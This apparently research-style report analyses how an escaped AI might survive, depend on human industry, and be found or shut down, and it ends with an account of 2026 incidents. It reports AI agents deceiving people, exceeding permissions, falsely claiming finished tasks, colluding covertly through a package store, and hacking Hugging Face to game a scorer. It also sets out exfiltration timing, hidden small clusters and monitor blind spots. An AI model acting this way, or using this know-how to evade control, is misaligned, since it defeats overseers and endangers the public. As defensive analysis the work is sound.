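While an escaped AI was improving itself, companies would be improving their AIs too. It would gain an advantage only if it improved faster than they did, despite having far fewer chips. In the AI Futures Project scenario, Agent-4 can't do this. It puts its chance of taking over the world at only 10 per cent, and it bargains early because it expects America's AI to overtake it.

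### Days, months or years

Humans might have only days to contest an escaped AI if it did most of its work before it left. If it was already a superintelligence, it could have found the software flaws it needed, recruited helpers and worked out how to hide while still running on its developer's computers. Escape would then be one of the last steps in its plan. Copying itself would take minutes, and one flaw in a widely used program could give it access to millions of machines at once.

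An escaped AI could gain a great many computers in a few days, but people would not necessarily have lost. Even the superintelligence in *AI 2027* leaves people alive for more than two years, because it needs robots first. To put itself beyond human control within days, an AI would also need something such as a pathogen ready to release or control of enough governments to prevent a response. It would have to get this before it escaped, and people might catch it trying.

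A window of months seems more plausible for an AI that is better than any human researcher but starts with only a few hundred chips. It has to find money and machines, improve itself with very little computing power, and win over people who can protect it. Each of these could take weeks even if it goes well, and the doubling example gives a range of about three months to a year for one of them. The AI could do several at once, though, so the total could be shorter than the sum of the separate delays.

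The best argument that humans could contest an escaped AI for years is that intelligence alone can't produce a chip factory. The AI would have to build or capture an industry while people tried to stop it. Defences might also improve in that time, as Buterin argues in *My response to AI 2027*. But this assumes that people would keep resisting. The AI could instead offer them cheap medicine and good advice, and they might build the industry for it.

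If humans could contest an escaped AI for only days, little besides automatic shutdowns and orders that officials had already signed could work. With a few months, governments could also use sanctions and inspections, or extend an existing treaty. They would need years to draft a new one.

More time to contest an escaped AI helps only if people use it. In *AI 2027*, people have more than two years between the arrival of superintelligence and the release of the biological weapons. They become more trusting with every week without an attack.

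## How long an escaped AI would depend on human industry

The superintelligence in *AI 2027* can't safely attack until robots can take over from the people who run its power stations and factories. How long a real AI would have to wait depends on which jobs people still do for it and how soon machines could do them. Gruetzemacher lists the kinds of infrastructure an escaped AI would need, but doesn't estimate how long any of them would run without people. Some would probably fail within days, while others might last for years.

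### Electricity

Thousands of utilities and private companies generate and deliver electricity, so an AI that lost one supplier could often find another. But only a few control rooms in each region balance supply and demand from second to second, and their staff can have a particular data centre disconnected.

Without people, most grids would probably fail within days or weeks. Gas-fired power stations burn gas about as fast as the pipeline delivers it, and coal-fired ones typically keep a few weeks' fuel on site. A nuclear reactor can run for 18 to 24 months between refuellings, but it normally shuts down if the grid around it collapses. Storms also bring down power lines, which people have to repair. To run a grid alone, an AI would need machines that could deliver fuel, repair lines and replace transformers.

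An AI that only wanted to survive could manage with much less. If it had 10,000 chips that each used 1.5 kilowatts, including cooling, it would need 15 megawatts. A solar farm of one or two square kilometres could supply that on average, with batteries for the night. The site might run for years with occasional repairs, but somebody would have to build it, and anyone with satellite images could see it.

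### Data-centre maintenance

A few large companies own many of the biggest data centres, and their software already handles most everyday faults. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's account of training one of its language models, records 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on about 16,000 chips. Staff had to intervene significantly only three times.

The data centre still needed them, because software can restart a job or move it to another machine but can't replace a broken part. Spare machines would let an AI put off repairs for a while. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, 2025) estimates that, to cope with chip failures, a large system needs 5 to 20 per cent more capacity than it uses.

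Automatic recovery also has limits. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes a cluster of 504 new Nvidia chips that had 17 failures in 55 days. Some faults needed only a chip reset or a reboot. But when the software kept trying to restart interrupted training by itself, it succeeded in only 4 of 12 cases (33 per cent). Manual recovery did worse, succeeding 12.5 per cent of the time.

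To replace human technicians, an AI would need robots that could swap servers and repair pumps, fans and cables. Cooling failures would be especially urgent, because chips can overheat within minutes.

### How long the chips would last

If nobody supplied new chips, an AI would have to live off the ones it had. SpaceDaily reported in December 2025 that a Meta study had found an annual failure rate of 9 per cent. This figure seems to come from the same 54 days of Llama training. Data Center Dynamics' *Meta report details hundreds of GPU and HBM3 related interruptions* gives 148 interruptions from faulty chips and 72 from their memory, in a cluster of 16,384 chips. Over a full year, that would be

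*(148 + 72) ÷ 16,384 × (365 ÷ 54) ≈ 9 per cent.*

If a fraction *f* of the chips breaks each year and nobody replaces them, the fraction still working after *t* years is

*(1 − f)ᵗ.*

An AI that started with 10,000 chips and lost 9 per cent of those remaining each year would have about 9,100 after one year, 7,500 after three and 6,200 after five.

Not every interruption means a dead chip, though, since many chips work again after a reset. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) gives later Meta figures that suggest a lower rate. Training on about 32,000 chips suffered 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, and the chips or their memory caused a little under a third of these. If each server held eight chips, such faults would affect about 3 per cent of chips a year.

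But other parts of a server can fail too, and hardware faults of all kinds caused 78 per cent of the interruptions. If every hardware fault permanently disabled a server, and faults occurred at random, about 48 per cent of the servers would be disabled after a year.

| Assumption | Yearly loss | Left after 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only chip faults count, at the rate in Salpekar and colleagues | 3% | 97% | 91% | 86% |
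| Only chip faults count, at the Llama 3 rate | 9% | 91% | 75% | 62% |
| Every hardware fault permanently disables a server | 48% | 52% | 14% | 4% |

The bottom row is too pessimistic, because software can get round many faults. The other two rows may be too optimistic, because the figures come from data centres with technicians and working cooling. Heat makes a large difference. *SSH-Net* (2026) analyses 19,319 chips in Titan, an American supercomputer, and finds 4,220 first failures over nearly seven years. Chips at the top of each cabinet, where the cooling was worse, failed more often than those at the bottom. (The raw count isn't a survival rate, because the data don't follow every chip until it fails.)

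SpaceDaily quotes sceptics who give AI chips a much shorter life of two or three years. Goedecke, in *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, traces one popular version of this claim to an anonymous quotation on social media. He reads Titan's records as showing that over 95 per cent of chips in the coolest positions lasted three years, and notes that Amazon's cloud business says it has never retired a server with Nvidia's A100 chip, which came out in 2020.

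Part of this disagreement is about money, because a company may scrap a working chip when a newer one does more with the same electricity. An escaped AI with no other chips would keep the old one. But if other AIs ran on new chips that were several times faster, the escaped AI could keep three-quarters of its chips for three years and still lose most of its strength relative to them.

### Making new chips

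Chipmaking is probably the most concentrated industry an AI needs. One company, TSMC, makes most of the world's advanced chips, mainly in Taiwan. It depends on the Dutch company ASML for the lithography machines that print the circuits, and no other company makes the most advanced kind.

Chip factories already move silicon between machines automatically, but engineers still maintain the machines and find out why a batch failed. The factories also need very pure chemicals, clean water and spare parts from hundreds of suppliers. An unattended factory would probably stop within days. An AI would have to automate the suppliers as well as the factory, or learn to make chips more simply. It could use less advanced chips, which many more factories make, but it would need more of them and more electricity to run them.

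People could stop the supply of advanced chips by closing a small number of plants. But this would take years to put pressure on an AI, because most of the chips it already had would keep working.

### Mining and transport

Mines are spread over many countries, although a few countries dominate the supply of some minerals. People drive most of the trucks and trains that carry the ore, and they crew the ships. If they stopped working, deliveries would stop almost immediately. An AI that wanted to build on a large scale would need self-driving vehicles, automated ports and robots to maintain them. One that wanted only spare parts could take metal from scrapyards and abandoned cars.

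Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, doubts that minerals would hold back an automated economy for long. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), he points out that mining makes up only about 1 per cent of output, so even a large increase in its costs would slow growth only slightly. He expects only oil to run short.

### Robots that build robots

All four industries need people because robots can't yet do enough of the work. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research organisation, consider how quickly that might change in *The industrial explosion* (2025). They expect three stages:

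1. **AIs direct human workers.** Workers become more productive, firms are better run, and more people take up physical work. Davidson and Hadshar guess that physical output might rise about tenfold.
2. **Robots replace the workers.** Automated factories build more robots, which build more factories.
3. **Much smaller machines copy themselves.** These might use nanotechnology, which builds things almost atom by atom, and could multiply much faster than ordinary robots.

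The number of robots in the world most recently took six years to double. Davidson and Hadshar estimate how fast robots could double their own numbers, first by comparing what factories produce with what they cost. In 2022, American manufacturers produced value equal to about half the value of their buildings and machines, so they would need about two years to produce the full value. Better management by AI might shorten this to a year or less.

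Their other method asks how long a robot would take to pay for its own construction. A simple calculation gives about five months. They lengthen this to one or two years to allow for practical obstacles, then shorten it to about a year because AI would also do the design and management work involved in building a robot. In the main text they suggest a first doubling in about a year, but in an appendix they say a few years is more likely in practice.

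They expect growth to speed up as robots become cheaper to make. The growth rate might double after the number of robots has doubled one to five times. As a rough upper limit on the growth rate, they cite fruit flies, which can double their numbers in days, and rats, which can do so in about six weeks. Davidson and MacAskill also discuss the case for weekly doublings in *When will AI transform the physical world?*

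Binder gets a similar answer for an economy that no longer needs human workers. He uses American government data on what 402 industries buy from one another to calculate that such an economy could double its output in about a year, or in well under two years allowing for construction delays. His result isn't quite independent of Davidson and Hadshar's, because they thank him for suggesting their first method.

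Binder also expects growth to start more slowly than the yearly doubling suggests. From today's economy, electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again. His data average over whole industries, so they can't show the effect of losing a single factory that everyone relied on. They are therefore a poor guide to how an AI would fare if its enemies were bombing its chip plants.

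### The dispute over bottlenecks

One critic of Davidson and Hadshar argued that robots can't build factories without raw materials, which take years to obtain. He said that finding a mineral deposit and showing that it is worth mining usually takes more than a decade, and that planning and building the mine takes over four more years. He expected prices to soar in the meantime. The reply was that the factory calculation already includes mining, because physical capital produces mines too. If a mine takes three years to build and robots double every year, the robots could build eight times as many mines every three years.

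The reply works for a robot economy that can plan ahead and build in peace. An escaped AI would start with very few robots, and existing mines produce far more than those robots could use. Its main difficulty at first would therefore be getting control of the mines, ports and power stations that people run.

Another critic compared the forecasts with China's industry, which, growing at 15 per cent a year, would take five years to double. Robots that doubled every two years would grow more than twice as fast. The forecast growth is much faster than any recent example, though the comparison doesn't show that it is impossible.

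### How many robots there are

Today's robot industry is small. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Production was doubling every six months, but most buyers wanted the robots for research or marketing, because humanoids can't yet do much useful work. Manufacturers also made about 570,000 robotic arms, mostly for electronics and car factories, but production of arms takes about eight years to double.

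Factories that make robots still employ people. RoboFab, an American factory, makes 150 to 500 humanoids a year and is meant to make 10,000 with 500 staff. Denain and Rivière think making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 20 factories the size of Tesla's Texas plant and 40,000 to 120,000 workers. A new factory takes six to nine months to build in China if cost is not a constraint, and usually two years or more in the West.

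The supply of parts also limits how many humanoid robots can be built. Each one needs 20 to 40 reducers, the gearboxes that let a small motor lift a heavy limb. The world makes enough reducers for about 500,000 humanoids a year, if none go to other uses.

Denain and Rivière also imagine a sudden surge in demand at the end of 2027. They think manufacturers could clearly make 1.5 to 3 million humanoid robots a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. They assume ordinary people manage the expansion, and they don't count robots that build robots, so an AI in charge might expand production faster.

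### Whether dependence gives people leverage

An AI might need human labour for years without giving most people any say in what it does. Denain and Rivière's largest estimate is 120,000 workers, a tiny part of the world's workforce. An AI could pay them well, and many would be glad of the work. Binder expects people to crowd into factories during a robot boom. Others might not know who they were working for, since a technician who receives an order to replace a server can't easily tell whether a person wrote it. The AI could also blackmail people, or get a government to force them to work.

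The 120,000 workers would need miners, drivers and electricians to supply them, so the AI would depend on many more people than it employed. Wages usually pass through banks, which can freeze the payments. Forced workers can sabotage the machines, especially if only they understand how the machines work. But paid or deceived workers will resist only if they find out what they are helping, and perhaps not even then.

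Existing hardware might also last as long as the AI needs it. If its plan takes three years and it loses 9 per cent of its chips a year, it can carry out the plan without new chips, so closing the chip factories would have little effect in that time. People would have more leverage if they threatened to cut off electricity or cooling, because the AI needs both continuously.

An AI that accepts losses depends less on human industry than one that is trying to grow. If some of its machines fail, the copies on the others keep running. Training a successor is much more fragile. Salpekar and colleagues estimate that a training run on 100,000 chips would suffer a failure every 18 minutes. Recovering with ordinary methods would take 10 minutes, leaving 8 minutes of useful work in every 18, or 44 per cent. Their method raises this to 80 per cent, but somebody still has to repair the failed machines.

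A patient AI could shut down most of its copies, save its spare parts and wait. This would make threats against its supplies less effective, but the AI would also be less dangerous while it waited. People could use that time to look for it and improve their defences. They would lose this advantage if they stopped looking because they assumed it had gone.

### What the AI needs to survive and what it needs to win

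An AI could take power from people long before it could survive without them. It needs electricity, repairs and eventually new chips to survive indefinitely. Disempowering humanity requires only enough force or political control that people can no longer decide what happens to them, and the AI could then order them to keep the power stations running.

Binder argues that governments have had to pay attention to their citizens partly because they needed them as taxpayers and soldiers, and that rulers who get their money from oil can often ignore them. An AI that still needed engineers would have a reason to keep them alive, but it wouldn't necessarily have to let them vote or give them other freedoms.

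Building weapons may also be easier than building a self-sufficient economy. Denain and Rivière estimate that the world made 16 million drones in 2025. After Russia's invasion of Ukraine, production of small attack drones began in artisan workshops and grew to more than 2 million a year, at first without purpose-built factories. An AI with human helpers could use the same approach. It would still need people to supply the motors and batteries, but it might have enough drones to threaten those people before it could make either part itself.

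Killing everybody would be much riskier for an AI that still needed people. Suppose it needs 10 million capable robots to run an industry without them, a number invented for this example. Davidson and Hadshar put the number of humanoids ever made, as of 2025, at under 100,000, many of them small companion robots. Even if the AI had 100,000 capable ones, it would need a hundred times as many, which is about 6.6 doublings, as with the chips in the earlier example. At one doubling a year, this would take about six and a half years. If the AI lost 9 per cent of its chips a year, it would still have more than half of them by then, so the chips might well last long enough. Electricity would be the bigger problem, because most grids would fail within weeks and 100,000 robots couldn't run them while also building a new industry.

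If manufacturers had already made 5 million capable humanoids by 2030, the same AI would then need only one more doubling. People would have built those robots for ordinary commercial reasons, perhaps without knowing that an AI had escaped. People's leverage over the AI would shrink with every robot sold, unless the robots had something like the expiring authorisations that Gruetzemacher proposes and the AI couldn't get round them.

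## Whether an escaped AI could be found and shut down

People can exploit an AI's need for electricity and chips only if they can find the machines it runs on. That is easiest when every copy is in a data centre that its developer already uses. The staff know the address and have the passwords, and if the software stops responding to their commands, somebody can cut the power to the building.

Even then, they would have to do things in the right order. Models like Claude and ChatGPT already run across several data centres, as Vox points out. If engineers shut these down one at a time, the copies in the others might use the delay to get out. Suppose the AI's weights take up 5 terabytes, or 5,000 gigabytes, and it can send one gigabyte a second over the internet. Sending out a complete copy would take

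*5,000 ÷ 1 = 5,000 seconds,*

or about 83 minutes. With ten connections of that speed it would take about eight. Engineers should therefore disconnect every site from the outside world at the same moment, and only then switch off the machines.

An escaped AI would be hard to find and shut down if it had copies on rented, hacked or privately owned machines in many countries. Nobody would have a list of those machines. Some owners wouldn't know what their computers were doing, and a court order from one country has no force in another.

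### Tests of whether AIs can spread

In 2025 the AI Security Institute, a British government body, tested how close AI models were to spreading without human help. Its *RepliBench* benchmark tests four abilities an AI would need: getting hold of its own weights, installing itself on new machines, obtaining money or computing power, and keeping its access for a long time without people regaining control.

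None of the seven models could do everything. The best had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries on 15 of the 20 kinds of task, and on 9 of the 20 in their hardest versions. That sounds more impressive than it is. If each try succeeds with probability *p*, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in ten is

*1 − (1 − p)¹⁰,*

which passes 50 per cent once *p* is about 6.7 per cent. An AI that had to get four such steps right in a row, with a 6.7 per cent chance at each, would manage it about once in 50,000 attempts.

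A developer may run many copies of the AI, though. If 300,000 copies each tried to escape once, about six would succeed, but about 280,000 would fail at the first step, and the developer's staff would very likely notice. The danger grows quickly as the AI becomes more reliable. If it had a 50 per cent chance of success at each step, one attempt in 16 would succeed, and a few copies could try without attracting much attention.

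The models did badly at passing identity checks, setting up lasting operations from scratch, and getting weights past realistic security. AISI expected them to improve at the identity checks because better image generators had appeared since the tests. Performance was also rising from one model to the next, so the 2025 results are a poor guide to what late-2026 models can do.

The tests also cover each part of spreading separately and use simulated versions of services such as payment systems. An AI that fails some of them probably can't spread by itself, but one that passes them all might still fail in the real world. Some models may have been more capable than their results showed, because a few claimed to have finished tasks they hadn't started and others refused to continue after noticing that they were in a simulation.

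These are tests of ability, and an AI that can copy itself won't necessarily try. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) describes an experiment on whether AI agents under heavy load, or short of resources, would decide by themselves to replicate. The researchers gave the agents ordinary work running an online service on a real cluster of computers, and the instructions never mentioned copying. An agent that copies itself to keep a busy service going isn't trying to escape, but it would still leave its developer with copies that nobody asked for and perhaps nobody counted.

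*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 recent studies. Only two dealt with autonomous replication, and their findings conflicted, so the reviewers called the evidence "speculative". That rating describes the quality of the evidence, not the likelihood of the danger, and the review covered only models released up to mid-2025. None of the 19 studies closely reproduced real conditions. For the most dangerous abilities that may be unavoidable, because no responsible researcher would release an AI onto the internet to test whether anyone could catch it.

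### METR's findings in 2024 and 2026

Joshua Clymer, Hjalmar Wijk and Beth Barnes had already considered what might happen if AIs could do all of this. In *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*, which METR published in November 2024, they concluded that it could be impractical to shut down rogue agents running on hidden clusters of chips. They disagreed about whether weak agents would ever reach a dangerous size.

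A hidden cluster needs enough memory to hold the AI's weights, which limits how small it can be. A server with eight 80-gigabyte chips holds 640 gigabytes, so weights of 5 terabytes would need eight servers, or 64 chips, which could run many copies of the AI at once. At 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, the cluster would use about 96 kilowatts, roughly as much as a supermarket. Inspectors who can spot a giant data centre in a satellite image would have little chance of spotting a cluster this small.

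If the agents worked in many separate groups, investigators who found one group might learn nothing about the others. Governments have failed for decades to eliminate some insurgencies and criminal networks organized this way. But agents that do more work leave more traces, and each new group needs more money and machines. Governments could probably keep rogue agents from using most of the world's chips, even if not all of them, and the agents would fall further behind as newer chips came out under tighter control.

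Both arguments could be right about agents of roughly human ability, which might be nearly impossible to eliminate but still too few to threaten anybody. Small numbers would be less reassuring with a superintelligence, since a few hundred copies might be enough to make something dangerous or win over a government.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes its first Frontier Risk Report, an assessment from February and March of that year. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to unpublished information about how the companies used them. METR examined what the agents could do, whether they would attempt something harmful, and whether the companies' safeguards would stop them.

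METR measured AI agents' abilities with six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's own systems. The agents could complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, as long as their progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an opponent, which an AI would need to stay hidden.

On hard tasks, the agents routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish the task or seem to have finished it. But METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had done something egregious to gain long-term power.

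METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It also concluded that the agents couldn't hide a large one if the company actively investigated, or keep one going if the company made shutting it down a high priority. METR warned that more robust rogue deployments would become substantially more plausible in the coming months.

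This is fairly good evidence that, in early 2026, a determined company would have found and shut down rogue agents on its own systems, but weaker evidence that agents could be stopped after escaping. Agents that can't hide from their developer would have trouble leaving unnoticed, but once outside, they would face investigators who don't own the machines and can't read the agents' reasoning.

Being able to read an AI's reasoning seems to matter a great deal for catching it. METR's three-week attack on Anthropic's monitoring succeeded with modest effort, but the monitors didn't see the attacking researcher's notes and brainstorming. METR says they would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had. The most advanced models of early 2026 had to work through hard problems in written language, so a monitor could read their plans. It couldn't read the plans of a superintelligence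 that was able to plan without writing anything down.

### Searching faster than the AI spreads

Investigators don't have to find every copy at once. The number of sites where an AI runs will fall as long as they close sites faster than the AI opens new ones. Suppose the AI increases its sites by a fraction *g* each month, and investigators then close a fraction *d* of them. After a month, the number of sites will have changed by a factor of

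*(1 + g) × (1 − d).*

If the number of sites running the AI grows by a fraction *g* each month, and investigators then close a fraction *d* of them, the number falls when *d* is greater than *g* ÷ (1 + *g*). If the AI doubles its sites every month, investigators have to close half of them every month just to stop the growth. If restrictions on chips slow the AI to one doubling every six months, its monthly growth falls to about 12 per cent, and closing 11 per cent a month is enough.

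Chip restrictions can help the search by slowing an AI's spread, even if they never lead investigators to a copy. If investigators closed 20 per cent of the sites each month, the number of sites would still grow by 60 per cent a month with the faster AI, but would fall by about 10 per cent a month with the slower one.

If an escaped AI were running at 1,000 sites and that number fell by 10 per cent a month, investigators would need more than five years to get down to one. It would probably take longer, because they would find the easiest copies first and the rest would be better hidden. A small team acting in secret could start such a search, but keeping it going for five years across dozens of countries would require treaties and permanent inspectors.

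Five years is no help if the AI reaches the point of no return in three months. A government that thought it had so little time would look for a way to reach every copy at once.

### Electromagnetic pulses

Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, looks at measures that the United States might carry out alone, at short notice and with worldwide effect: a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, a shutdown of the global internet, and AI tools for hunting the rogue AI. He leaves out local measures, such as cutting the power to a data centre. He assumes an especially difficult opponent, an AI that has spread around the world, threatens people on a large scale and no longer needs human maintenance.

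For the pulse, the United States would explode nuclear warheads in space. Each explosion would produce an extremely brief electric field at the ground, of up to about 50,000 volts per metre. The field creates a voltage in anything that conducts electricity, and a conductor one centimetre long would pick up

*50,000 × 0.01 = 500 volts.*

That can destroy the small components attached to it. Longer wires pick up more, so equipment on long cables is in greater danger.

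Buildings weaken the field. Metal walls without windows reduce it by a factor of ten, which would leave 50 volts in the same conductor, and concrete and masonry also help. Much modern equipment also has some protection against static electricity. Vermeer thinks data centers may be especially well shielded, although they would be the main targets. Nobody can find out how much damage a pulse would do without setting one off.

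Its reach is also smaller than people tend to assume. To produce the strongest field, a warhead has to explode less than about 100 kilometres up. More than a million square kilometres might feel some effect, but only about 100,000 would get more than three-quarters of the peak. Vermeer estimates that covering the mainland United States at that strength would take 50 to 100 explosions. The Earth has about 150 million square kilometres of land, so covering a tenth of it would take

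*15,000,000 ÷ 100,000 = 150 explosions.*

The explosions couldn't all happen at once, because the atmosphere has to recover after each one, and nobody knows how long that takes. An AI that survived the first few would have some warning of the rest.

The pulse would probably do more harm to power grids than to chips, since grids have the longest wires. Everybody would lose electricity, including the AI. Vermeer doesn't estimate how many people would die. Most deaths would presumably come afterwards, as water pumps, hospitals and food deliveries stopped. Engineers would have to replace burned-out equipment before they could reconnect the power, which they wouldn't have to do after a deliberate blackout. If the AI had shielded robots or good backups, people might also have destroyed the computers they needed to fight it.

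The other great danger is nuclear war. Other countries would detect the American warheads in flight and could not tell that the target was an AI. Vermeer writes that without communication and convincing signals beforehand, the attack would look exactly like a pre-emptive nuclear strike, and even friendly nuclear powers might respond. The United States would therefore have to persuade every other nuclear power first, which would take a lot of diplomacy, though the measure appeals to people because it seems to need none.

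Vermeer concludes that an electromagnetic pulse may not be a workable option. If authorities know where the AI is, they can cut the power there instead, and if they don't, they would have to set off pulses over most of the world.

### Shutting down the internet

The aim of shutting down the internet would be to stop the AI from making more copies and existing copies from working together. The internet has no central switch, so Vermeer looks at three approaches to shutting it down, which governments could combine.

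**Routing.** The internet consists of many thousands of separate networks, which exchange information about the destinations each can reach. A few very large companies carry traffic between the others. If they all withdrew their routes at once, nearly the whole internet would become unreachable. But an American president would have to get almost all of these companies to act together, and most are probably outside the United States. Automatic systems might treat the change as a fault and reverse it, and a capable AI might find routes through smaller networks.

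The domain name system translates names that people can remember into numerical addresses. It relies on 13 root servers run by 12 organisations. Nine of these organisations have their headquarters in the United States, and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan, so the US government could plausibly get them to shut the servers down. Most lookups would fail only after about a day, because other computers keep their own copies of the information. The shutdown might then cut off most human users but barely hinder an AI, which could use the numerical addresses directly.

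Engineers could physically disconnect the exchanges where networks meet and the places where undersea cables come ashore. There are more than 1,000 exchanges and more than 600 existing or planned cables. A few carry a very large share of the traffic, and Vermeer thinks disabling the 10 to 20 biggest exchanges and some important groups of cables would disrupt most of it. The rest could still travel over satellites, connections within countries, and private cables owned by large technology companies. Disconnecting everything would take thousands of people at hundreds of sites and the agreement of almost every government.

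The number of deaths is hard to estimate here too, and Vermeer doesn't give a figure. Emergency services, traffic control, payments and parts of the power system rely on the internet, so the harm would depend on which of these failed and for how long. For example, many people would have trouble buying food after a week without card payments, though an hour without them would only be a nuisance.

None of the three approaches would remove the AI from the machines it was already on. People would still have to find the copies, and investigators in forty countries would have to work together without email or video calls. Governments could prepare by setting up radio networks, printed contact lists and couriers, but they would have to do this before the shutdown because it would be very difficult afterwards.

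Vermeer's analysis casts doubt on the idea that fast action by one country could work where agreement would fail. He chose these measures partly because the United States might be able to carry them out alone, but he found that most would depend on foreign companies or governments. His pessimism doesn't extend to measures that countries had planned together, which he didn't examine in detail. He thinks coordination before a crisis could open up other options, including quick local and national responses that do less damage.

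*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* uses the term "off switch" to mean an ability to monitor and restrict dangerous AI work around the world, which governments would have to develop together. The tools they built to stop AI developers could also be useful against an escaped AI, as long as they were finished in time.

### What a partial shutdown could gain

A shutdown that leaves some connections open can still slow an AI down. Sending 5 terabytes at one gigabyte a second takes about 83 minutes. If the only route left carries 10 megabytes a second, it takes

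*5,000,000 ÷ 10 = 500,000 seconds,*

or nearly six days. The AI could still spread, but each copy would take about a hundred times as long to send, and a week-long transfer over a scarce connection is easier to notice.

A partial shutdown would do much less to stop the copies from coordinating than to limit the AI's spread. A detailed plan might fill one megabyte, which a slow connection can carry in a fraction of a second. Copies of the same AI might not even need to communicate, since they could have agreed on a plan beforehand, or each could work out what the others would probably do. A partial shutdown is therefore a better defence against an AI that is still spreading than against one that already has enough copies and is ready to attack.

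Cutting the connections between regions would also help the search, because the AI couldn't reinfect a cleared region from the next one. In the earlier example, the AI started with 1,000 sites and investigators closed 20 per cent each month, but the AI replaced some of them, so getting down to one site took more than five years. If the AI couldn't open any new sites, the same effort would take about two and a half years.

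No country could stay offline for that long, but governments could reconnect hospitals, banks and waterworks within days and keep large clusters of AI chips offline for months. An AI that needs 64 advanced chips can't run on a hospital's appointment system or the computer that controls a water pump, although it could store some of its files there.

Shutting down the clusters would work only if governments knew where they were and essential services could manage without them. Hospitals that had come to rely on AI would need the manual backups that Gruetzemacher and others recommend. The 64-chip figure isn't fixed, either. Researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance from smaller models, and a superintelligence might find more, so governments would need a wide margin of safety.

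Destroying copies gains time as well, even if many survive. Suppose a shutdown eliminates 90 per cent of them. To recover, the AI has to multiply its numbers by ten, which takes

*log₂(10) ≈ 3.3 doublings.*

If a shutdown eliminated 90 per cent of an escaped AI's copies, the rest would take about seven weeks to grow back to the original number if they doubled every two weeks, and nearly seven months if they doubled every two months. Eliminating 99.9 per cent would gain three times as much time. Most of that extra time would come from eliminating the last few per cent of the copies, which are the hardest to find, so a government might do better to eliminate 90 per cent quickly than to wait until it could eliminate nearly all of them.

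These gains could help a great deal if people use the time to fix the software flaws the AI had used, inspect data centres or get a reluctant government to join in. If they turn everything back on without doing any of this, they will face the same AI seven weeks later.

### Copies that come back

Disks keep their data without power, so a copy of the AI that was running when a blackout began may start again when the power returns. The AI can also come back if a company wipes its machines and then restores them from backups made after the AI got in. Gruetzemacher's rule about removing the threat before lifting the restrictions is meant to prevent this.

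Engineers could lower the risk by restoring services in stages. They might first reload machines from software older than the escape, then connect them to a small separate network and watch for unexpected activity before reconnecting them to outside networks. This depends on knowing when the AI escaped. If investigators date the escape to March but it happened in January, a backup from February could include a copy of the AI.

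They would also have to decide when to stop looking. Suppose they think there is a 50 per cent chance that a copy has survived, and that if one has, they would have a 30 per cent chance of finding it in any month. If they search for a year and find nothing, the chance that a copy is still out there falls to

*(0.5 × 0.7¹²) ÷ (0.5 × 0.7¹² + 0.5) ≈ 1.4 per cent.*

That might be low enough to start carefully reconnecting the big clusters. But it assumes the copy is active enough for people to notice. A copy sitting idle on a disk gives investigators much less to find. If their chance of finding it is only 2 per cent a month, after a year without a sign of it there is still a 44 per cent chance that it exists.

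Searching harder would improve those odds only a little, so limiting what a surviving copy could do might make more sense. If every large cluster had inspectors and ran only approved software, a dormant copy that reactivated might have nowhere to run. Governments would have to maintain these controls for as long as the copy might exist, and they would probably never be sure that it was gone.

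## How quickly the AI incidents of 2026 were noticed and contained

People can't start searching for an escaped AI until they notice it has escaped. In 2026, AI agents from several companies got into computers they weren't supposed to access. The dates of these incidents give some evidence of how long people take to notice and respond. The best-documented case is the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in July.

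### How the attack began

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, using a set of 898 tasks called ExploitGym. In each task, an agent has to exploit a particular software flaw and bring back a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. The agents worked in sandboxes, closed environments meant to keep them off the internet, but they could install software from an internal store called Artifactory. According to OpenAI's technical report, 198 of the tasks have never been solved by any model. Agents stuck on these were the most likely to look for another way to pass.

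The research groups METR and Redwood Research sent three people to OpenAI to investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart had discovered each other through Artifactory. They created folders and used the names as messages. Between 8 and 13 July they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack.

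The agents soon worked out how to calculate the flags, but they believed an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. As far as Wijk and colleagues know, OpenAI had never set up such a check. Wijk and colleagues think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the scorer worked, while OpenAI gives more weight to the explanation that they were looking for the answers. On either account, the agents were trying to pass a test, and nothing suggests they were trying to get away from OpenAI.

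### Warnings before the attack

People at OpenAI had seen parts of this behaviour several times. Around 26 May, 46 days before the attack, an internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board and noticed agents reaching the internet without permission.

On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged a scan of the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and saw that the agents were using Artifactory to pass messages. On-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop. Agents had gained administrator rights over Artifactory the day before, and they kept using those rights for another week.

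Late on 4 July, the agents sent Artifactory so many requests that it stopped working. Responders discovered the break-in the next day and took Artifactory offline. They had a rebuilt version running early on 6 July, and OpenAI restarted its hacking tests on 7 July. Agents had found a different flaw and were back on the internet less than 48 hours after the rebuilt version came online.

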